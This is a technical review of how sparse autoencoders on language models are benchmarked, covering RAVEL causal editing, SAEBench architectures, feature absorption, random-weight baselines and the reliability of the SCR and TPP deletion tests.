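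Their second test measures control. They remove latents from an activation, add latents from a prompt that differs in one attribute, and check whether the model's next word matches the one it gives with that prompt's real activation. In the main experiment they remove and add one latent each. Standard autoencoders did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary, even when trained on the task. Top-k and gated autoencoders, two newer designs, were competitive with it. Freezing the decoder's directions at their random starting values made the results much worse, so training had found useful directions.

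This is the best result for autoencoders among the comparisons here, but the test is easier than RAVEL in two ways. First, the most successful edits use a search to pick the best latents for each pair of prompts, while a RAVEL mask has to use the same latents for every city. Second, the new prompt has the same repeated name and word order as the old one, so a latent that mixes all three attributes brings in the correct values of the other two. In RAVEL, copying a mixed latent from Tokyo to Paris also copies Tokyo's other attributes.

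Makelov and colleagues knew that mixed latents could pass their test. In their example, an autoencoder with a separate latent for every combination of names and word order could make perfect edits by swapping one latent. They therefore also measure how much of the activation an edit removes. This measure catches wholesale replacement, but it is a less direct check than asking the model about the attributes that should have stayed the same.

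Training on the task seems to matter as much as the autoencoder's design. The researchers also trained top-k autoencoders on the general training data of a small model that writes children's stories, then tried to change which animal or sport a child in the story loves. An edit with the supervised dictionary put the new animal ahead of all others in 73% of cases, close to the 77% from inserting a real activation. Changing up to eight of the autoencoders' latents did not match this.

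They also found two tendencies in autoencoders that could leave latents entangled or scattered. If one attribute contributes larger vectors than another at the same place, the autoencoder tends to learn latents mostly for the larger one. When they shrank the larger attribute, more latents for the smaller one appeared. Autoencoders also tend to split simple attributes across several latents. Word order has only two values here, but the autoencoders divided it among ten or more latents with no clear individual meaning. Splitting may not be the main obstacle in RAVEL, though, since the training constraint in *C²R* (2026) reduces it but leaves the RAVEL score about the same.

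### Is DAS a fair yardstick?

DAS arguably has an unfair advantage over autoencoders, because it trains on edits like those in the test. An autoencoder learns its latents once, and they must cover cities, grammar, computer code and everything else in its training text. Mueller and colleagues agree that DAS's first place is unsurprising, and treat it as a standard for methods that learn without labels. Karvonen and colleagues also gave their supervised reference ten passes through the training data and the autoencoders' masks two, because the reference has more to learn.

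The objection is right that the gap between DAS and an autoencoder doesn't show which method is better at discovering concepts that nobody has thought to label, which DAS can't do at all. But where DAS succeeds, an autoencoder whose latents covered the same directions could do equally well, so we can't attribute the autoencoder's failure to the model.

In GPT-2 small, this argument is weaker than a score of 94 suggests. Chaudhary and Geiger trained and tested on the same 40 cities, and each vector has 768 numbers, so DAS could easily have fit those cities individually. Llama2-7B provides better evidence, because the MDAS country feature also worked on new cities there, though much less well.

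The comparison with neurons avoids this problem of unequal supervision because the same kind of mask selects both neurons and latents. Using neurons requires no additional training, so training an autoencoder helps here only if its latents separate facts better than neurons do.

Sparse autoencoders do help for other purposes. Karvonen and colleagues chose the one latent most closely related to a concept, such as a profession or the language of a text, and trained a classifier on that latent alone. Every autoencoder they tested did significantly better than single coordinates of the residual stream. These results are compatible with the poor results on edits, because a mask can include any number of neurons, so it no longer matters much whether a concept is concentrated in one place. A latent can also be a good sign that a text is in French even if we can't swap it safely.

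One reasonable complaint about the GPT-2 study is that its models are old and small. Karvonen and colleagues found that several of their measures behaved differently in a model with 160 million parameters than in Gemma-2-2B, probably because the smaller model represents the tested concepts less robustly. MIB mostly addresses this complaint by using larger models and newer public autoencoders. Some recent autoencoders get respectable scores. One in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reaches 0.717 on the SAEBench version of RAVEL, where the supervised reference scored 0.87. But that comparison is rough because the researchers first rescaled the activations, and we can't tell from it how neurons would have done.

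The strongest remaining defence of sparse autoencoders is that they may need training data closer to the task. MIB used autoencoders trained on general text, whereas Makelov and colleagues got their best results from autoencoders trained on the task itself. Huang and colleagues trained theirs on Wikipedia sentences about the right kinds of entity, and they scored no better than an edit that does nothing. However, that test used the standard autoencoder design and chose latents with a classifier. None of these studies compared neurons with a newer autoencoder trained on text about cities, using the same mask for both.

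## Does the design or training of a sparse autoencoder change its score?

The autoencoders tested on GPT-2 small differed in several ways at once, so we can't tell from their scores whether a better design would separate facts better. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to compare designs under equal conditions. They trained over 200 autoencoders on the same 500 million tokens of text in the same order, using residual stream vectors from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B or of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. The autoencoders cover seven designs, three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and a range of sparsities, usually measured by L0, the average number of latents active on a token. At an L0 of 80, the widest autoencoders use about one latent in 800 on an average token.

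SAEBench has eight measures. One covers reconstruction, one covers how easily a language model can describe each latent, two cover how well latents match known concepts, and three test the effects of deleting or suppressing latents. The eighth is the version of RAVEL described earlier, in which a trained mask selects the latents to swap.

### How the designs differ

The basic design uses the ReLU function and an L1 penalty on the latents. The penalty pushes every active latent towards zero, including those that should be strongly active, so the autoencoder underestimates their values. Several newer designs avoid this by limiting the number of active latents instead of penalizing their size.

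A TopK autoencoder, like OpenAI's for GPT-2 small, allows only $K$ active latents per token. It needs no sparsity penalty, so it is trained mainly to reduce reconstruction error. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens. With $K = 80$ and 2,000 tokens, it keeps the 160,000 largest latent outputs across the batch, so one token might use 120 latents and another 40.

JumpReLU gives each latent $i$ its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. If $z_i$ is the encoder's output for that latent, then

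$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Weak signals disappear, and strong ones pass through at full size. Two other designs in SAEBench, gated and p-annealing autoencoders, were also designed mainly to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity.

The Matryoshka design, named after Russian nesting dolls, changes what the latents have to reconstruct. It arranges them in nested groups and trains each group to rebuild the vector without help from the latents outside it. If $\hat{x}^{(m)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

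$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}^{(m)} \rVert_2^2 .$$

In one version, the groups contain the first 2,048, 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and then all 65,536. The smallest group has too few latents to give every city its own, so training should favour general concepts there, such as Europe. Larger groups can add the details that distinguish Paris from Lyon.

### When a specific latent absorbs a general one

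Nested training could help with feature absorption. Suppose an autoencoder has one latent for Asia and another for India. Both should be active on the token "Mumbai". But if the India latent's direction also includes the Asia direction, the India latent can represent both concepts, and the Asia latent can stay inactive. The Asia latent then represents "Asia, except India".

Training for sparsity encourages absorption. If the Asian part and the specifically Indian part of Mumbai's vector each have length 1 and are at right angles, representing them with two separate latents incurs an L1 penalty of 2, while a single latent along their sum incurs only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. With TopK, absorption frees one of the $K$ active latents to represent something else.

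This could make editing harder. To change Paris's continent to Mumbai's, we would swap the Asia latent, but its value for Mumbai is zero. Swapping the India latent as well would supply the continent, but it would also supply the country. The mask would therefore score lower on either Cause or Isolation. In a Matryoshka autoencoder, a small group of latents may include the Asia latent but not the India latent, and that group must still reconstruct Mumbai's vector. This makes the Asia latent more likely to be active for Mumbai.

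SAEBench measures absorption only on spelling, for example by checking whether a latent for words that start with S fails to activate on "short". A low score is therefore indirect evidence about absorption in latents for countries and continents.

### SAEBench's results on RAVEL

Matryoshka autoencoders have the highest RAVEL scores among the widest autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, at L0 values from 40 to 200. The basic ReLU design scores lowest. Karvonen and colleagues write that the other five designs are often hard to tell apart on SAEBench's measures, although researchers developed them mainly to improve reconstruction.

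At an L0 below 100, Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct vectors slightly less well than BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and gated autoencoders, which places them fifth of the seven designs. A researcher who chose an autoencoder by its reconstruction error would therefore pass over the design that does best on RAVEL.

However, Matryoshka autoencoders are often no better than the others above an L0 of 200, and their advantages may shrink or vanish at smaller widths. Karvonen and colleagues mention margins of 30% to 40% for hierarchical designs, but they single out absorption and one of the deletion tests, so these figures do not give the size of the lead on RAVEL.

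Wider autoencoders generally reconstruct better and have latents that are easier to describe. But in most designs they score worse on absorption and on a deletion test, while wider Matryoshka autoencoders score about the same or better. The researchers suspect that in the other designs, wide autoencoders split a concept into ever narrower latents. Matryoshka autoencoders' nested training keeps the general latents because the smallest group of latents still needs them for reconstruction, which could explain why the design's advantage is clearest at the largest width.

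RAVEL scores also generally rise with L0, and seem to be best at values above 400. Researchers usually prefer an L0 between 20 and 200, partly because sparser latents tend to be easier to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that strict sparsity forces several concepts into each active latent, which makes them harder to edit separately. A higher L0 also improves reconstruction, which may raise scores because SAEBench's RAVEL test leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. It may also help by giving the mask more active latents to combine.

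### Reducing absorption directly

If absorption were the main obstacle to clean edits, reducing it should raise the RAVEL score. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a training penalty that discourages both absorption and the splitting of concepts. This penalty compares how two latents behave over a whole batch, whereas an ordinary sparsity penalty treats each token separately.

For each latent, C2R finds the other latent with the most similar decoder direction. If $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ list the activations of the two latents over the batch, the penalty for the pair is

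$$\rho_{ij}^2 \big( \lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2 \big),$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of their directions, or zero if the similarity is negative. The cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, so latents for unrelated concepts incur little or no penalty.

To see why this helps, suppose 100 tokens name Asian cities, ten of them in India, and the Asian and Indian parts again each have length 1. With separate latents, the Asia latent is active on all 100 tokens and the India latent on ten. With absorption, the Asia latent is active on only 90, and the India latent is active on the other ten, with strength $\sqrt{2}$.

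| Penalty | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| L1, summed over tokens | 100 + 10 = 110 | 90 + 14.1 = 104.1 |
| Sum of the two batch norms | 10 + 3.2 = 13.2 | 9.5 + 4.5 = 14.0 |

Compared with keeping separate latents, absorption lowers the L1 penalty but raises the sum of the batch norms. The factor $\rho_{ij}^2$ strengthens the second effect, because the India latent points partly in the Asia direction only if it has absorbed that direction. Jin and colleagues prove that their penalty discourages absorption under a condition that held for 88.1% of the absorbed pairs they checked.

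On Gemma-2-2B, adding C2R to a BatchTopK autoencoder reduced absorption and splitting without harming reconstruction. Its RAVEL score stayed about the same. Matryoshka autoencoders had even less absorption, but they reconstructed less well.

Jin and colleagues present the unchanged RAVEL score as good news because their penalty did no harm. But it also means that substantially reducing absorption did not noticeably improve the edits. The spelling test may be a poor guide to absorption among geographical facts, or the mask may already be able to compensate for absorbed latents. Either way, Matryoshka's lead on RAVEL may not come from its low absorption.

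### Training on the model's output

A different approach is to change what training penalises. Ordinary training penalises every error in the rebuilt vector equally, whether or not the error affects later layers. End-to-end training, which was used to train the Apollo autoencoders, also penalises changes in the model's output. It takes far more computation because each training step must also run the language model.

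Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, tested a cheaper version that trains on reconstruction first and adds the output penalty only near the end. The loss in this final stage is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big),$$

where KL measures how far the model's predictions on the rebuilt vector differ from its original predictions. The number $\alpha$ changes with every batch so that both terms have the same size. Fine-tuning on 25 million tokens closed 20% to 50% of the gap in prediction loss between the model with rebuilt vectors and the original model.

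Karvonen then applied 15 million tokens of this fine-tuning to autoencoders from SAEBench. RAVEL scores improved substantially for the ReLU autoencoders but fell for the TopK ones, though the TopK changes were smaller and less consistent. The difference may arise because ReLU autoencoders start with worse reconstruction and underestimate latent activations, which leaves more error for fine-tuning to correct.

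Autoencoders trained end-to-end, with the combined loss from the start, had notably lower RAVEL scores than those trained the ordinary way, whether or not the ordinary ones were fine-tuned at the end. Yet the end-to-end autoencoders preserved the model's predictions about as well as the fine-tuned ones. Two autoencoders can therefore be equally good substitutes for the original vector and still differ in how well their latents separate facts.

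The arrangement of the training data might explain part of the difference. Ordinary training can shuffle vectors from many texts, while end-to-end training has to process whole passages in order, so each batch contains related tokens. But when Karvonen used 32 passages per batch instead of two during fine-tuning, the SAEBench results barely changed. He also suggests that end-to-end latents may describe the model's own computation more faithfully, even though they separate human concepts less cleanly. If so, a lower RAVEL score would not necessarily mean a worse autoencoder.

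### Autoencoders with random parts

All these comparisons assume that a high RAVEL score depends on what the autoencoder has learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this assumption by training autoencoders while keeping some of their weights at or near random starting values. They used three variants:

- With a frozen decoder, every latent keeps a random direction, and training can only change when and how strongly it is active.
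- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to. Training adjusts the threshold for activity and the direction that the latent adds to the vector.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction may move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. This allows a turn of at most 37°.

The researchers then ran SAEBench's version of RAVEL on the trained autoencoders and the frozen variants. The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs. Variance explained measures how well an autoencoder reconstructs its input, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average vector.

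| Autoencoder | Variance explained, BatchTopK | RAVEL, BatchTopK | RAVEL, JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.720 | 0.722 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.728 | 0.739 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.641 | 0.623 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.430 | 0.562 | 0.591 |

At this layer, only one of Korznikov and colleagues' random baselines, the soft-frozen decoder, matches trained autoencoders on causal editing, though they conclude that the baselines do in general. Its small lead is well within the variation between runs (standard deviation 0.04 to 0.05). The other two baselines score clearly lower than trained autoencoders, and the researchers' significance tests confirm both gaps.

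An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5. The trained BatchTopK autoencoder scores 0.22 above that baseline, the version with a frozen encoder 0.14 and the version with a frozen decoder 0.06. The frozen-encoder version therefore achieves almost two thirds of the trained autoencoder's gain, even though its latents respond to random patterns.

Poor reconstruction may account for some of the remaining gap. A frozen encoder with a different kind of random initialization explained only 11% of the variance and scored 0.400, worse than changing nothing. The frozen variants in the table also reconstruct the vector poorly, so their scores may understate how well their latents separate facts.

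The researchers repeated the test at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, where every autoencoder, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. Random and trained autoencoders score about the same at these layers only because none does much better than an edit that changes nothing. Gemma-2-2B may already have moved the relevant facts to later tokens by layer 19, as GPT-2 small does in its later layers.

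### Poor features, an easy test or a helpful mask?

The match between trained and soft-frozen autoencoders could mean that ordinary training doesn't find the directions the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues support this explanation with artificial data built from known directions. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each vector by adding about 20 of them. Then they trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity.

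When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found three of the 3,200. In a more realistic version, with a few common directions and many rare ones, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right directions. But real features are unlikely to be as independent as these artificial ones, and TopK did not repeat its success on real vectors, where its frozen variants again came close to the trained version.

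However, a soft-frozen decoder is much less random than it sounds. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's vectors, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that can turn by up to 37° can reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any direction training pushes it towards. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of pointing close to a given feature. This rules out a single latent carrying the continent by itself, but the mask can swap many latents together.

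Suppose 25 latents each have a component of 0.6 along the continent direction and a component of 0.8 in an unrelated random direction. If all 25 change by the same amount, their continent components add up to $25 \times 0.6 = 15$. The random components mostly cancel, leaving about $\sqrt{25} \times 0.8 = 4$. The combined change has a similarity of

$$\frac{15}{\sqrt{15^2 + 4^2}} \approx 0.97$$

with the continent direction, so the edit can be quite precise even though every latent in it is imprecise. This calculation only illustrates the geometry, and nobody has shown that the masks work this way.

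Results with tighter limits on the decoder also suggest that small learned adjustments make a large difference. The BatchTopK score is 0.712 with a minimum similarity of 0.9 and 0.681 with a minimum of 0.95. Korznikov and colleagues describe these scores as largely stable, but a completely frozen decoder scores only 0.562. Letting each direction turn by up to 18°, as the 0.95 limit does, therefore recovers about three quarters of the gap between a frozen decoder and full training.

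The mask probably also raises the score, because it can select from 73,728 latents and the score doesn't reward selecting only a few. The results at higher L0 fit this explanation. At an L0 of 320, the soft-frozen BatchTopK autoencoder reaches 0.78, while the trained one stays between 0.72 and 0.74. Higher RAVEL scores at high L0 are therefore not good evidence that the autoencoder has learned cleaner concepts. But the mask can't account for the whole score, because the completely frozen decoder scored lower than the trained one.

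Full training has an advantage when the number of latents is limited. Korznikov and colleagues also repeated SAEBench's classifier test, which measures how well the latents most closely related to a concept can identify it. With five latents, accuracy was 0.849 for the trained BatchTopK autoencoder and 0.723 for the soft-frozen one. With one latent, it was 0.721 and 0.659. Full training seems to concentrate concepts in fewer latents, which matters to a researcher who wants to inspect them. The RAVEL score doesn't reflect this advantage because the mask can use as many latents as it needs. Limiting the mask to five or ten latents would make the RAVEL test more informative.

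For now, a RAVEL score near 0.72 is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. The natural-gradient paper reports a score of 0.717, the average of 0.698 for Cause and 0.736 for Isolation. This is no higher than the soft-frozen scores, although the comparison is rough because the training differed.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current tests, not as proof that sparse autoencoders don't work. They recommend that researchers who propose a new design also train its three frozen variants and report the gap on each measure. They tested ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on language models, but tested the Matryoshka design only on artificial data. The Matryoshka design's lead on RAVEL is the best evidence that design matters, so the most useful next step would be to compare a Matryoshka autoencoder with its soft-frozen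 version.

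## What do tests that delete features measure, and how reliable are the scores?

A swap can change a model's answer without altering most of the latents that carry a fact. Suppose ten latents each add 1 point of evidence for Europe on the token "Paris", and a single latent adds 12 points for Asia on "Tokyo". The model names the continent with more points. If we copy the Asia latent's value from "Tokyo" to "Paris", Asia wins by 12 to 10, although all ten Europe latents are unchanged. Deletion is harder because setting nine of the Europe latents to zero still leaves Europe ahead by 1 to 0.

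Karvonen and colleagues added two deletion tests to SAEBench, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), to measure completeness as well as isolation. Completeness means that a small group of latents captures the whole concept. The researchers argue that changing a few important latents can be enough to redirect a model, but setting latents to zero removes a concept only if the group includes every latent that represents it.

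It isn't always necessary to delete every latent. If the model needed at least 5 points before it would answer "Europe", deleting six of the ten latents would be enough. The argument also depends on a limit on how many latents can be deleted, since deleting all of them would remove any concept. SCR and TPP therefore delete a fixed number, from 5 to 500, and Karvonen and colleagues mostly report results for 20. The mask in their RAVEL test has no limit on how many latents it can select.

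The deletion tests also differ from RAVEL in that they check what a linear classifier can still read from the edited vector, rather than running the language model on it. This makes them faster. On the same graphics card, SCR takes 6 minutes per autoencoder and TPP takes 2, while RAVEL takes 45. But a good score can't show that the model uses the deleted latents, for the same reason that a successful probe can't.

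### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

SCR grew out of SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* as a way to correct classifiers. A person examines the features that influence a classifier and deletes those that seem irrelevant to its task. Marks and colleagues report that the classifier then generalises better.

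Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of the autoencoder. One of their datasets consists of professional biographies labelled with the person's profession and gender. In the version that SAEBench uses, the test works as follows:

1. Build a biased training set in which all professors are men and all nurses are women, and train a linear classifier to tell the two professions apart. Both profession and gender predict the right answer, so the classifier learns to use both.
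2. Measure its accuracy on a balanced set that also contains female professors and male nurses. A classifier that used only gender would be right half the time.
3. Train another linear classifier to predict gender, and rank the latents by how much they contribute to its decision.
4. Set the top $n$ latents to zero.
5. Measure the biased classifier's accuracy on the balanced set again, without retraining it.

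The contribution of latent $i$ in step 3 is

$$I_i = (d_i \cdot w)\,\big(\bar f_i^{\,\text{women}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{men}}\big),$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, $w$ holds the weights of the gender classifier, and $\bar f_i$ is the latent's average activation on each group of biographies. SCR ranks latents by the absolute value of this number. A latent that is equally active for women and men gets a zero, whatever its direction.

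The score is the share of the possible improvement that the deletion achieves:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{deleted}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{biased}}}.$$

$A_{\text{biased}}$ and $A_{\text{deleted}}$ are the accuracies from steps 2 and 5, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. Suppose the biased classifier gets 65% of the balanced set right, deletion raises this to 80%, and the best classifier gets 95%. The score is then $15/30 = 0.5$. If the deleted latents also carried information about profession, accuracy could fall to 60%, giving a score of $-5/30 = -0.17$.

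The 2024 version included a closer imitation of SHIFT. The researchers took the latents that most affected the biased classifier and deleted those that the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged unrelated to profession. Claude's ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings, but the scores with and without its filter had a correlation of 0.81. SAEBench does not use the Claude filter.

That saves money, but it removes SHIFT's main attraction, which is that a person can notice a misleading latent without having labels for it. SCR needs gender labels to choose its latents, and someone with those labels could try erasing gender directly with a linear method like LEACE. SCR makes sense as a way to compare autoencoders, which is how it was introduced, but not as a good way to repair a classifier.

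### Deleting one profession at a time

SCR needs texts with two labels that researchers can correlate on purpose, but TPP needs only texts sorted into classes. SAEBench uses five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five product categories from Amazon reviews. For each class, the researchers train a classifier to separate it from the others and find the latents that contribute most to recognising it. They then delete one class's latents at a time and test all five classifiers.

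Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the classifier for class $j$ before any deletion, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the deletion of the latents for class $i$. The score is the average loss for the targeted classifiers minus the average loss for the others:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

(Karvonen and colleagues print both subtractions the other way round. A successful deletion would then have a negative score, but the scores they publish are positive.)

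As an example with three professions, suppose the classifiers lose this many percentage points of accuracy:

| Latents deleted | Accountant classifier | Dentist classifier | Filmmaker classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Dentist | 5 | 30 | 1 |
| Filmmaker | 3 | 3 | 16 |

The targeted classifiers lose $(20 + 30 + 16)/3 = 22$ points on average, and the other entries average $18/6 = 3$, so the score is 19 points, or 0.19. An autoencoder would get the same score if its deletions lowered the targeted classifiers by 40 points and the others by 21, so TPP has the same weakness as RAVEL's average. A low score could mean that the deletion missed most of the relevant latents, or that it removed latents that several professions share.

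### Signs that the two tests disagree

In SAEBench, SCR and TPP often rank autoencoders differently, although they have nearly the same purpose and should mostly agree. TPP scores are best when more than 400 latents are active on an average token, while SCR scores peak at a moderate number.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing about professions or products. On TPP, these autoencoders unexpectedly scored higher than those trained on the finished version of the same model. The researchers caution that this comparison may be misleading because classifiers are less accurate on the random model to begin with. On SCR, the autoencoders trained on the finished model scored much higher, as expected.

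Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found another conflict between TPP and SCR when they varied how much the smaller groups of latents in a Matryoshka autoencoder count in the loss. They trained ten autoencoders at each setting. TPP scores were best when each group counted about three quarters as much as the next larger one, but SCR scores were better when the smaller groups counted for more. The researchers wrote that the two tests should measure the same thing, and said they did not fully understand why the results differed.

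### Running the same test five times

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of SAEBench's tests, including SCR, TPP and RAVEL. He co-authored SAEBench and worked on its absorption test.

He began by running each test five times on one public autoencoder, which has about 65,000 latents and was trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Only the random seed changed, so any variation in the scores had to come from the test. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest difference that would reliably separate two autoencoders, each tested once, is

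$$\Delta = t\,\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 2.78 \times 1.41 \times s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores contain noise. The factor $t$ comes from a standard 95% test and is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
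| RAVEL, Cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| RAVEL, Isolation | 0.736 | 0.018 | 0.071 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 500 latents deleted | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| Classifier on five latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

(The last figures for Isolation and for TPP with 10 latents follow from Chanin's formula; the others are his.)

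Chanin treats 10 deleted latents as the standard setting for SCR and TPP, but TPP is nearly useless for single comparisons at that setting. If one autoencoder scores 0.025, another has to score about 0.064, more than two and a half times as much, before we can trust the difference. Deleting 20 latents, as Karvonen and colleagues prefer, doesn't solve the problem, because the smallest reliable difference is then about 0.063 and the mean score is 0.045.

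SCR is less noisy relative to its scores. Chanin found a similar pattern on three other autoencoders, including one for GPT-2 small and one for Llama-3.1-8B, although SAEBench's version of RAVEL runs only on Gemma.

### Why RAVEL's average is steadier than its parts

RAVEL's disentanglement score varies far less than either of the two parts it averages. If the errors in the two parts were independent, the standard deviation of their average would be

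$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0.019^2 + 0.018^2} \approx 0.013,$$

which is about 13 times the observed 0.001. The errors must therefore largely cancel, so that a run with an unusually high Cause score has an unusually low Isolation score. On a narrower autoencoder, with 16,000 latents, they cancel less completely. The average there has a standard deviation of 0.003, compared with about 0.007 for independent errors.

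This is probably because RAVEL's mask is trained with equal weight on Cause and Isolation. Training should therefore end near a point where a further gain in one score lowers the other by about the same amount. Different seeds may select slightly more or fewer latents around that point, which raises one score and lowers the other but barely changes the average.

The average doesn't distinguish a weak edit from one that also changes things it shouldn't, and the scores that make it up are too noisy to compare after a single run. A difference of 0.05 in Cause between two autoencoders could easily be due to the random seed. By Chanin's formula, running the test five times per autoencoder would reduce the smallest reliable difference in Cause from 0.075 to about 0.03.

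Chanin's threshold of 0.004 for the average applies to two particular autoencoders, not to two designs. Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen BatchTopK autoencoders outscored the fully trained ones by 0.008 on average, which is twice the threshold but small compared with the variation of 0.04 to 0.05 from retraining. To show that one design is better, researchers have to train it more than once.

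### Scores that fall as training continues

For his next check, Chanin assumed that scores on a test of quality should not fall as an autoencoder trains for longer. He trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, each for 1.5 billion tokens, three times as many as in SAEBench. He saved 28 snapshots of each autoencoder and ran the tests on them.

TPP scores rose during training for all four autoencoders with 10 or fewer latents deleted, but fell for all four with 50 or more deleted. SCR scores also fell for all four with 50 or more deletions. With 10 deletions, they fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. RAVEL's disentanglement score rose, while its Cause and Isolation scores stayed nearly flat.

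This seems to contradict the 2024 paper that introduced the deletion tests. Karvonen and colleagues made the same check there, deleting up to 50 latents, and found that scores rose on average. But most of the rise came early, with SCR reaching 85% of its final value in the first 20 million tokens, and Chanin measured his trends only after the first 100 million tokens. A quick rise followed by a slow decline would fit both results, though the experiments also used different layers.

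A test may still be valid if its scores fall with longer training. Longer training could improve reconstruction while making latents more specialised, so that information about gender spreads over more of them. A lower SCR score would then be accurate. Chanin calls the conclusion that less training is better "clearly incorrect", but this is less obvious for separating human concepts than for reconstruction.

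He also asked whether the tests can tell similar autoencoders apart. He trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each and calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the variant, from retraining and from fluctuation between snapshots. For RAVEL's disentanglement score, the variant accounted for 25%, retraining for 26% and fluctuation for 49%. RAVEL's average was still one of only seven measures, out of the 34 he examined, that did well enough to rule out chance with confidence. For the Cause score, the variant accounted for 2%.

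On nine measures, including the Cause score and SCR and TPP with 10 deletions, each of the three rounds of training produced a different winner. Chance alone would give three different winners 38% of the time on any one measure, so Chanin treats this as an illustration of the noise, not as separate evidence. On these measures, a researcher who trained each variant once and announced the best one could have named any of three winners, depending on the round.

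### Autoencoders with known answers

A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin needed autoencoders whose quality he could calculate. This is impossible for a real language model because nobody knows its true features, so he used artificial vectors. Each vector is the sum of a few directions from a known set of 16,384, and each direction represents a feature. Some features are more common than others, and some are arranged in hierarchies, so that a specific feature appears only with a general one.

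He trained 35 autoencoders on these vectors, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity, each with 4,096 latents. He measured their true quality by pairing latents one to one with known directions and averaging the cosine similarities of the pairs. The artificial version of SCR trains a classifier on examples where two features always occur together, then deletes the latents linked to the feature the classifier shouldn't use. The artificial version of TPP uses groups of four related features in place of professions.

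The table gives the rank correlation between each test's scores and true quality. The correlation is 1 if the test ranks the autoencoders correctly, 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the correct one, and −1 if its ranking is reversed.

| Test | 10 latents deleted | 100 deleted | 500 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP on rarer features | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

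At the standard setting, a TPP score gives almost no information about which autoencoder is better. The last row was meant as a control, because autoencoders with only 4,096 latents have no room for the rarer features, so a good test should give no useful ranking there. But TPP ranks the autoencoders better on those features than on the ones they could have learned. Chanin also measured quality by checking whether latents are active on the right inputs, and TPP with 10 deletions had a correlation of −0.69 with that measure.

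At 10 deletions, SCR looks acceptable for comparing trained autoencoders, but it scores a perfect one too low. Chanin built an autoencoder whose latents exactly match 4,096 of the true features, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

The fixed number of deletions might explain this. A perfect autoencoder needs one latent per feature, so nine of the ten deletions fall on other latents, some of which may help identify the feature the classifier is supposed to use. If an autoencoder spreads the unwanted feature over ten latents, fewer deletions fall on other latents. This effect would be much stronger with 500 deletions, which fits the correlation of −0.64. Chanin doesn't test this explanation, but if it is right, SCR penalises the concentrated representations that completeness was supposed to reward.

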